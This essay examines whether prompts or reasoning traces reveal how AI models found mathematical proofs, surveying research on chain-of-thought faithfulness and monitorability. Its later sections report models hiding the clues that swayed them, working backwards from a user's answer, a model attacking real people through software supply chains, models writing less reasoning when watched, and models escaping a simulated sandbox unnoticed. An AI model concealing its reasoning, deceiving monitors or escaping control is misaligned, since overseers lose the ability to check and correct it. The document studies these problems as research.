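In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from how they show that it is right (the context of justification). A published proof belongs to the context of justification. It usually omits the failed attempts and lucky guesses, and may present the steps in a different order.

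Even an expert's explanation of a proof may differ from the reasoning the model used. GPT-6 Astra disproved the first problem on Bloom's website, about how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra built a sequence of matrices with determinants tending to zero. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural. A prompt based on Bloom's version might work very well, and might teach the mathematics better, but it would be a poor record of what Astra did.

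The procedure for finding a reproducing prompt also favours justifying the result over recording how it was found. Suppose the original run spent hours on a mistaken idea, and the way it failed suggested the right one. An accurate history would include the mistake. But if fresh runs succeed without it, the tester will cut it, because the aim is a short prompt that works. Each round of editing may therefore make the prompt more reliable but less accurate as a record of the original run.

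Research on people suggests that asking the model itself to write the prompt may not avoid this problem. In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, and give plausible explanations instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

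They also discussed an older experiment that is closer to mathematical discovery. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and many of them then solved the puzzle in under a minute. Most did not mention the hint. One, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging through trees.

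Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, and are right when the plausible cause is the real one. As evidence, they pointed out that observers who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants.

A model that writes its own reproducing prompt without access to the original trace is in the same position as those observers. The copy of Fable that wrote SonOfLilit's prompt had seen the Jacobian counterexample but not the run that found it. Its one advantage over an outsider was that it presumably had the same weights as the original, so it might tend to use the same approaches. One could test whether this helped by having an unrelated model write a prompt from the same problem and result. If both prompts described the same route, the test would provide no evidence that Fable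 had special insight into its own work.

For its August narrations, OpenAI reduced the guesswork about how the original runs reasoned by giving the model its old traces, but outsiders can't compare the narrations with those traces. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that even the outside experts who checked the unit-distance disproof saw only an edited trace.

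### Useful reconstructions

A reconstruction can be useful even if it is inaccurate. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a full reasoning trace from a question, its answer and, in some experiments, a summary of the original trace. They then trained small "student" models on these rebuilt traces and measured their scores on standard tests.

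When the closed model was GPT-5.4 mini, one student, Llama-3.1-8B, improved by about 10 points on a set of competition problems after training on rebuilt traces, from 42.1 to 52.4 percent. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries alone lowered its score to 16.4 percent. Most of the 36-point difference between the two training methods therefore reflects the harm done by the answers and summaries.

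It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini, because the model that rebuilt the traces had learned what a trace looks like from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Training Llama on R1's own traces raised its score further, to 59.6 percent. Another student, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 28.3 to 43.7 percent on a harder science and maths test, whether it trained on the rebuilt traces or on R1's. The evidence that GPT-5.4 mini contributed is stronger when the rebuilding model learned from the traces of a much weaker model. Qwen then scored 31.6 percent with the rebuilt traces and 19.7 percent with the weaker model's own.

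R1's real traces are public, so Zhang and colleagues could also reconstruct those and compare the results with the originals. A model trained on the weaker model's traces produced reconstructions about 81 percent as long as the originals. These scored 53 out of 100 for shared words, while those from a model with no special training scored 35. We would expect any two solutions to the same problem to share some words, so this overlap can't show that the reasoning was the same.

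The rebuilt traces sometimes trained student models better than the real ones. In a test where the rebuilding model had learned from R1 itself and saw no summaries, Llama scored 62.0 percent after training on the reconstructions and 59.6 percent after training on R1's actual traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because real traces contain dead ends and backtracking, while a reconstruction that starts from the answer goes straight to it. So the reconstructions may have been more useful because they were less faithful to R1's reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their traces for closed models match the hidden ones. They say this doesn't matter for their purpose, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know how the closed model reached its result.

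Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* that asking open models to show their reasoning can change that reasoning. Asking the closed model is therefore not a neutral way to find out whether its original run reasoned the same way as the fresh one.

### How much routes vary between runs

Running the same model on the bare problem, without suggesting a route, may give the best evidence of the route the original run took. If ten such runs succeed and all take the same route, we can be 95 percent confident that the model takes other routes in at most about 26 percent of its successes. The original run then probably took that route too, provided it had similar instructions and tools. If the ten runs split evenly between two routes, they give little reason to favour either.

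Adamczewski and Bloom seem to have made the only measurements of how often repeated runs on hard problems use the same argument, and they found a lot of variation. GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős problem 126 four times. The problem is to show that if you take n whole numbers and multiply together the sums of all pairs, the number of different primes dividing the result grows faster than log n. The four proofs contained three distinct arguments, so only one of the six pairs of proofs shared an argument. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74, about graphs that are nearly two-colourable, also contained three arguments, so between three and six of the 15 pairs matched, depending on how many disproofs used each argument.

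If someone had published just one of the four proofs of problem 126, a fresh run that proved the result again would probably have used a different argument. But the two disproofs of the problem about sums of subsets were essentially the same, so runs don't always differ. Adamczewski and Bloom say these judgements came from a superficial examination. Differences in budget and set-up may also have caused some of the variation. More data would be expensive, since the attempts on the benchmark had already cost over $220,000 in total.

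Smaller models on easier problems seem to vary less. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose 150 competition problems that could each be solved in several ways. They counted two solutions as different approaches if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different view of it, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Among 16 correct solutions to the same problem, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters used 2.3 approaches on average, and one with 7 billion used 2.0. After further training that rewarded correct answers, both averaged about 1.8. A language model sorted the solutions by approach and agreed with human labels 85 percent of the time.

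Lee and colleagues also found that judging a solution's approach by its wording is risky. After they made small changes to the phrasing and notation of solutions without changing the approach, two common similarity measures rated solutions with the same approach as less similar than solutions with different approaches. A tester who compares a fresh run with a published proof by counting shared phrases could make the same mistake.

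Asking a model for several solutions reveals routes that a single answer would not show, but may still miss some. Yang and colleagues asked four leading models for multiple strategies on 20 problems, then repeated the request twice. The total number of distinct strategies rose from 144 to 167 and then to 177. So the absence of a route from one batch of runs is weak evidence that the model couldn't have taken it.

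In the largest comparison of repeated proofs, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items both cited by the number that either cited. Two proofs that each cite ten items and have eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap was about 0.68 between Claude's runs, but only 0.37 between Claude's proofs and those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

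Those figures exaggerate how far Claude's proofs differ from Euclid's, because Claude often cited basic definitions and axioms that Heath's text leaves unstated. Li and colleagues had a model classify the proofs, with some checks by human experts. About 68 percent followed the human argument at a different level of detail, 5 percent had identical citations, and 27 percent took a different route. Claude was fairly consistent about when it departed from Euclid, but two departures from the same proof may not be alike. The *Elements* is also among the most widely reproduced books in mathematics, so recall may have made the runs more similar than they would be on a new problem.

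Even a model that knows a published proof may prove the result differently. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* examined nine model proofs of conjectures settled in a later preprint and found that three included an independent argument. It also found that a response could begin by noting the existing proof and still not simply repeat it.

### What a prompt changes inside a model

Two prompts can look very different but have much the same effect inside a model. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in open models using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many signals called features. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to work step by step activated a particular feature. Prompts such as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" activated it too, some more strongly.

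The feature responded to more than the style of the text. A prompt that had the model restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore", but without doing any calculations, activated the feature even less than asking for the answer alone. When the researchers artificially boosted the feature as the model began to write, without asking for any reasoning, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 24.5 to 73.3 percent. With a step-by-step prompt, the model reached 79.3 percent.

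A reproducing prompt might therefore work mainly because it puts the model into a general reasoning mode, in which case many other wordings would work as well. However, the feature doesn't show which method the model used, since it would presumably be active whether the model summed the odd numbers by induction or with squares. It also doesn't show that the reasoning is good, because prompts that activated it more strongly didn't produce higher accuracy. He and colleagues needed access to the models' internal activity, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model.

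A prompt may also depend on the habits of one model. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used an automated search to improve prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on formal algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions. The search added specific advice, such as when to use a particular theorem about polynomials. DeepSeek scored 100 percent in algebra with the final prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on both tests with the final prompt than with a handwritten one. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the improvements often rely on habits specific to one model.

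This is weak evidence of poor transfer. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 questions. If so, Claude's two losses were one question each, and so was DeepSeek's gain in algebra over the better handwritten prompt. The largest difference was in the opposite direction, with GPT-5.4-mini solving about five more algebra problems with DeepSeek's prompt than with the same handwritten one. Alfageeh and colleagues' tests of shortened prompts are better evidence, although they covered only one easy task.

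### Which model should do the fresh run?

The original model is the best choice for finding out how the original run reasoned. Its fresh runs have the same weights, so the approaches they take without hints are a reasonable guide to the ones it was likely to take before. Knowing which model someone used is not enough, though, because the people using it can also make a difference. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two teams who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem in cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart.

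A later version of a model is often easier to access, but it may have different preferences and be more likely to recall the result. Li and colleagues also ran the Euclid experiment with Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model. It took a different route from the human proof on only 34 of the 465 propositions, or 7 percent, compared with 27 percent for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra did so on 35 percent. Inferring Opus's routes from either newer model would have been misleading, although these figures come from single runs and human experts didn't check them.

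Success with a different company's model shows that the prompt contains something that more than one system can use. This makes the prompt more promising as an explanation of the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about the original run. If several unrelated models took the same route without hints, that would suggest the route is natural and make it somewhat more likely that the original model took it too.

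Agreement between models that have read the same explanation is much weaker evidence. In Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, five open models answered medical calculation questions with or without another model's reasoning. A language model had first removed any stated answers from that reasoning. Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, but they often agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 percent of the questions right with no reasoning text, but only 24 percent with a much smaller model's reasoning.

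## Would the full reasoning trace settle the matter?

The obvious way to check a reproduction is to compare it with the original reasoning trace. For example, suppose the closed model proved that the first n odd numbers add up to n². If its trace shows that it first calculated 1, 4, 9 and 16, then guessed the pattern and looked for an induction, a prompt about nested squares doesn't reflect how the model found the proof. Running the prompt again could not have revealed this, however many times it succeeded.

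The full reasoning trace would settle much of the matter, but it might not show why the model reached its answer. Models can write steps that had no effect on the answer and leave out things that did.

### What a trace records

A complete trace shows which ideas the model tried, where it dropped them, and what it wrote just before the decisive step. Bubeck and colleagues used a trace to check that GPT-5 Pro had not searched the web, and Feng and colleagues scanned traces for copied solutions. In the Jacobian case, the trace would probably show whether Fable started from a polynomial like van den Essen's, multiplied polynomials as Tao did, or did something neither of them thought of.

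A full reasoning trace is better for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. If a prompt's central idea appears nowhere in the trace, the prompt probably describes a different route. Even if the idea does appear, the model may have reached its answer another way. For example, the model calculated the first four sums, but the trace would look the same whether or not they helped. The theorem about odd numbers was surely in its training data, and it might have calculated the sums only because worked solutions often begin with examples.

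To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to run experiments. They add something to the question or alter the trace, then see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a clue

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a clue pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the clue presumably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the clue.

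Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using clues such as an expert's supposed opinion. The clues changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that left out the clue tended to be longer, so a long trace can still be incomplete. When further training taught models to exploit clues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

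Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. One clue was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The written clues changed the answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the traces acknowledged the clue in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4 percent when the clue was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

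These rates vary a lot with the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's clues were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Another way of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. Young also ran each question only once without a clue, so some of the changes in answer may have been due to chance. Even the best model left the clue out of one trace in ten.

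The difference between traces and final answers was larger. A rough keyword search found the clue in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" acknowledgement of the clue. That seems too strong, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question can leave out most of the trace for ordinary reasons. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would usually miss the clue.

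*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted clues directly into the reasoning traces of three open models and let them continue, running each of 50 questions 100 times per model. As the title suggests, the clues affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge them.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many parts working at once, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A trace that never mentions the professor might still contain the reasoning by which the professor's opinion changed the answer.

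They tested this by separating two effects. Write x for the question and x_h for the question with the clue. Let c and c_h be the traces the model wrote for each, and let p_h be the probability it gives to the answer in the clue. Then

direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the suggested answer when the clue is added but the trace the model wrote without it is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the clue is left out but the trace the model wrote after seeing it is used. Suppose the probability is 10 percent with neither the clue nor the new trace, 30 percent with the clue alone and 40 percent with the new trace alone. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 30, so much of the clue's influence passes through the trace.

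With the professor clue, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even in traces that never mentioned the professor. These traces therefore influenced the models' answers. But a reader would see only the arguments for the suggested answer, not what had led the model to look for them. Similarly, a model's written steps could all contribute to a proof without ever mentioning the paper the model was drawing on.

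Zaman and Srivastava also found that repeated sampling made some models more likely to mention the clue at least once. For gemma-3-4b-it, the chance of at least one mention of the professor in 16 tries was close to 90 percent, while the other two small models stayed below half. A model would reach about 90 percent even if it mentioned the professor in just 13 percent of its traces, so the high figure offers limited reassurance to someone trying to explain an original run, who has only one original trace.

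### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Other tests change the trace and leave the question alone. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a model with 175 billion parameters:

1. They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer was already the final one, the model hadn't needed the rest.
2. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model may have been ignoring the trace.
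3. They replaced the whole trace with dots, to see whether the extra computing time was enough to improve the answers.
4. They reworded the trace, in case the phrasing contained information that a human reader would miss.

In one problem, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The answer is 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent instead of 7.2. The model was evidently using its written reasoning to reach its answer.

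Lanham and colleagues found that the full trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, and rewording the trace made little difference. So when the trace helped, the gain seemed to come from its content. Larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks.

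More recent experiments locate the point where the answer settles. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces from three open models after each sentence and forced an answer. Let p_i be the probability of the model's preferred answer after i sentences. The increase from one sentence to the next is

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1),

and the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The answer therefore tended to settle suddenly, after 43 to 68 percent of the trace for gpt-oss-20b and only 13 to 23 percent for a Gemma model, depending on the test.

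The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed 20 percent of those after it. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because the first also removed everything after the boundary, while the second left the original derivation for the model to use.

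Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it. Many of these steps look like careful rechecking, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. If a check had changed the answer, the boundary would probably have come later. The experiment shows that these checks made little difference, but it doesn't rule out that they could have caught an error.

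Before the boundary, the models often became confident in other answers and then abandoned them. Separate gpt-oss-20b runs on the same problem tended to consider the same alternatives, with a typical overlap of 0.71 on the measure that Li and colleagues used for Euclid's proofs. If closed models behave similarly, the abandoned answers in an original trace could help show whether a fresh run followed the same reasoning. It isn't clear how well this would work for proofs, which rarely have a short answer whose probability can be tracked. Another limitation is that Scalena and colleagues studied only traces that had made the model much more confident.

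Another problem with cutting a trace, *CRoS* (2026) points out, is that it removes information as well as reasoning, so the answer may change just because the model now has to guess. When researchers rewarded models for answers that changed under this test, the models wrote shorter and less informative traces. Rewarding models for answers that changed when mistakes were inserted into the trace made them correct themselves less. A model can therefore score well on these tests while writing a worse trace.

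### Traces from the wrong problem

Some surprising evidence comes from models that learned to write irrelevant traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each square by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the number remaining, and it always explores the square with the lowest score next. Each line of a trace records a square that A* has found or finished with, so a program can replay the trace and spot any illegal step.

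One model learned only from mazes and their solutions, and solved 10 percent of new mazes. A second also learned to write A* traces and solved 79.9 percent. A third learned from mazes that each came with the right solution but a trace from a different maze. It solved 83.3 percent, although every trace it wrote with a correct solution was invalid.

The third model did much better when it wrote a trace, but the trace would have misled anyone who read it to learn how the model found the path. The extra text may have given the model more room to compute. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from dots, but their model had not been trained to use them.

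No company deliberately trains its main models on shuffled traces, so this shows what is possible, not what Fable or Astra does. When the traces matched the mazes, 97.7 percent of correct solutions came with valid traces. But that share can be lower on unfamiliar problems. For a model trained on fewer mazes, it fell from 88 percent on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52 percent on the hardest. Training that rewards correct answers could also lower it. In a model trained on another kind of maze, such training raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent but reduced the share of correct solutions with valid traces from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

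The effect also appears outside mazes. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment with ordinary language models that answered questions. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those trained on correct traces.

### Written reasons and internal causes

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compare its written reasoning with its internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using circuit tracing, a method that estimates how internal signals called features influence each other and the output.

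When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation resembles those of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment more than a reasoning trace.

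In another case, the reasoning Haiku wrote before its answer was misleading. A user asked it to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, and mentioned having got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. Its internal activity showed that it had arrived at 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4.

Nobody can suggest the answer to an open problem in this way, but a model could work backwards from a result it remembers. These are selected examples from an older model. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

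Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the situation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people outside the test through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So its stated belief that the targets were simulated probably doesn't fully explain the attacks.

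### When the model has to write things down

In many of these experiments, the model could have answered without writing anything, or the clue gave it an answer. A proof of an open conjecture is different. A standard language model puts each token through a fixed number of processing stages, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before choosing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least some of the text must contribute to the answer.

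The evidence broadly supports the idea that a model relies more on its reasoning trace when it needs the trace to solve the problem. Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its traces most for algebra problems, where it got 28 percent right without them. It relied on them least for three sets of science questions, where it got 82 to 96 percent right without them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found signs of empty steps on several tests with simple answers, but not on two that required heavy computation.

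Researchers who monitor AI systems have found traces useful in practice. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that models with longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the trace worked far better than looking only at actions and final outputs.

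Monitoring is easier than explaining a discovery, though, because a single line about a plan to cheat may be enough to catch a model. A mention of number fields doesn't explain what led the model to them. The maze experiment also shows that a model's performance can depend on writing a piece of text without depending on what that text appears to mean.

A more basic limit is that the trace may reveal little about where a decisive idea came from. A model can't work through a long proof without writing, but it may come up with the key construction while processing a few tokens. The trace would then show well how the model developed the idea, but many readers expect a reproducing prompt to explain where the idea came from.

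### How much newer models can do unwritten

In December 2026, AISI reported that models can now do much more without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

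The most relevant result comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the report, GPT-6 Astra can, without writing out any steps, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

Proving a major conjecture would take a student far more than 40 minutes, so Astra should still have to write out much of the proof. But 40 minutes is enough to prove many lemmas, and perhaps to notice that a particular construction might work. Astra's trace could therefore skip larger steps than an older model's, including steps that someone trying to understand the discovery would most like to see.

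AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models were better at this, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test involved explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. Traces for hard mathematics are often very long, which should make deliberate omission harder.

The effect of training on this ability is less clear. OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, made one small open model more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning text. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control. The study also found that better basic language prediction and some design changes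 improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

Some models also appear to consider who might be reading. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model might write a different trace if told that the laboratory would publish it as an explanation.

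Even without such a warning, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI told Mills that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). If OpenAI released the full traces of Astra's Erdős proofs, readers might therefore learn less from them than they hope.

Monitoring only a model's actions is also becoming less reliable. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal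 or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

### What a summary leaves out

Outsiders usually get at most a summary of the trace, as with ten of OpenAI's October results. There is little direct evidence of how much a summary leaves out. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how often one model caught another secretly doing an extra task. Access to GPT-5's full traces raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. Access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, which METR had only as summaries, helped much less. The summaries may be part of the reason, but the monitors already caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. A better test would compare full and summarised traces of the same runs.

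Rewording alone may do little harm, since Lanham and colleagues' model answered about as well with a paraphrased trace. The larger risk is that the summary leaves out something important. The person or model writing it will probably know which idea worked and may keep only the steps that led to it.

A passing remark can also matter more than the main argument. Suppose a model mentions once in its trace that the problem resembles an old olympiad question. A summary of the mathematics could reasonably omit that remark, even though it might be the best evidence in the trace about whether the model recalled the answer. The final answers in Young's tests were also shorter accounts by the same models, and they omitted most mentions of the clue.

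Summaries also make experiments harder. To find out whether a sentence in the trace affected the answer, researchers need to remove or change it and let the model continue. A company with the original trace could do this, but someone with just a summary could only test how the summary affects a new run. If that run succeeded, the summary would have worked as a reproducing prompt, and like any such prompt, it could have leaked the answer or led the model to it by a different route.

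Full traces are not always a practical substitute for summaries. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort produced some 130 billion output tokens. At roughly three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person reading without a break would need over 700 years to finish. Readers need summaries of such work, but they also need the full text to check those summaries. They could then search the text for the central idea of a reproducing prompt, or read the passages around a step that the summary skips.

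## What evidence would show that the reasoning has been understood?

Someone could have a model's full reasoning trace and a prompt that reproduces its result every time, and still not understand the reasoning. Whether the reasoning has been understood depends on who is supposed to understand what. A model might understand its own proof, a person might understand why the theorem is true, or a person might understand how the model found the proof, which is what a reproducing prompt should explain. Any of these is possible without the others. Tao worked out much of the Jacobian counterexample without knowing how Fable had found it. Someone with Fable's trace might know everything it tried and still not see why the map sends three points to one.

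### Understanding as a set of abilities

The feeling of having understood something is poor evidence that one has understood it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that people can have the feeling without understanding, and can understand without having the feeling. Conspiracy theories, for example, give some people a strong sense that they understand.

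Abilities are easier to test. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills says that someone who understands why a fact is true can follow an explanation of it and restate that explanation in their own words. They can also work out the fact from the reason and give the reason when told the fact, and they can do both in a similar but different case.

The first n odd numbers add up to n² because each odd number can be drawn as an L shape of dots that enlarges a square. Someone who understands this should be able to adapt it to cubes. Enlarging a cube k blocks wide means covering three faces, filling in three edges and adding a corner, which takes 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks. So 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 should equal 4³, and it does. They should also know where the idea stops working. If the sum starts at 3 instead of 1, the first dot is missing, so the total is always one less than a square, as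 in 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. Someone who had only memorised the formula would have no reason to expect either result.

Understanding a run involves the same abilities. If a person knows why a model found a proof, they should be able to predict which changes to the problem or the prompt would have made it fail. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility".

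### Simplifying AI proofs

Mathematicians have been asking what it would take to understand AI proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people understanding. By that definition, 17 million lines of Lean that nobody has read are not a proof.

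Idrissi (2026), a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, takes a more moderate position in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He thinks knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof isn't illuminating, but he doesn't consider the work "done" until he sees what makes the statement true. This view seems more useful than arguing over the word "proof", since it lets us accept the Lean check and still ask for an explanation.

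Mathematicians are already doing some of that further work on Landau–Siegel zeros. L-functions are generalisations of the zeta function that help mathematicians study how primes interact with other numbers. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 where one of these functions equals zero. OpenAI's October release included a proof that there are none, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians have been posting simpler and simpler versions since. Ben Green, of the University of Oxford, found an elegant one in conversation with GPT-6 Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto's version, which builds on Green's, is three pages long. Barreto said he had been aiming for more elementary tools, and the proof got shorter as a result.

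A three-page proof is usually easier to understand than a long one, but it doesn't show that anyone has understood it. A model can do the shortening, and Barreto used both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales who assembled another of the new proofs, works in a way that gives better evidence. He generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Instead, he asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. If he succeeds, he has shown that he can follow the argument and restate it. The number of times he has to go back is also a rough measure of how much the explanation left out.

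Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests judging how comprehensible a proof is by its length, relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Letovsky is not a mathematician, but wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how a machine might understand programs. The cycle double cover proof fits his idea well, because it takes only three pages by citing the 8-flow theorem instead of proving it. Defining a repeated pattern once and referring to it by name can also shorten a proof.

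This measure has a drawback for reproducing prompts, because a prompt can be short by relying on what the model learned in training, and a human reader may know much less of that. Even other models often failed with the shortest prompt that Alfageeh and colleagues found. Before treating a short prompt as a good explanation, someone should check whether a person can use it.

Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into what he calls canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). Finding the right proof would be excellent evidence that people understood the theorem, but weaker evidence that they understood the model, which produced the first proof.

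### Knowing a definition without being able to use it

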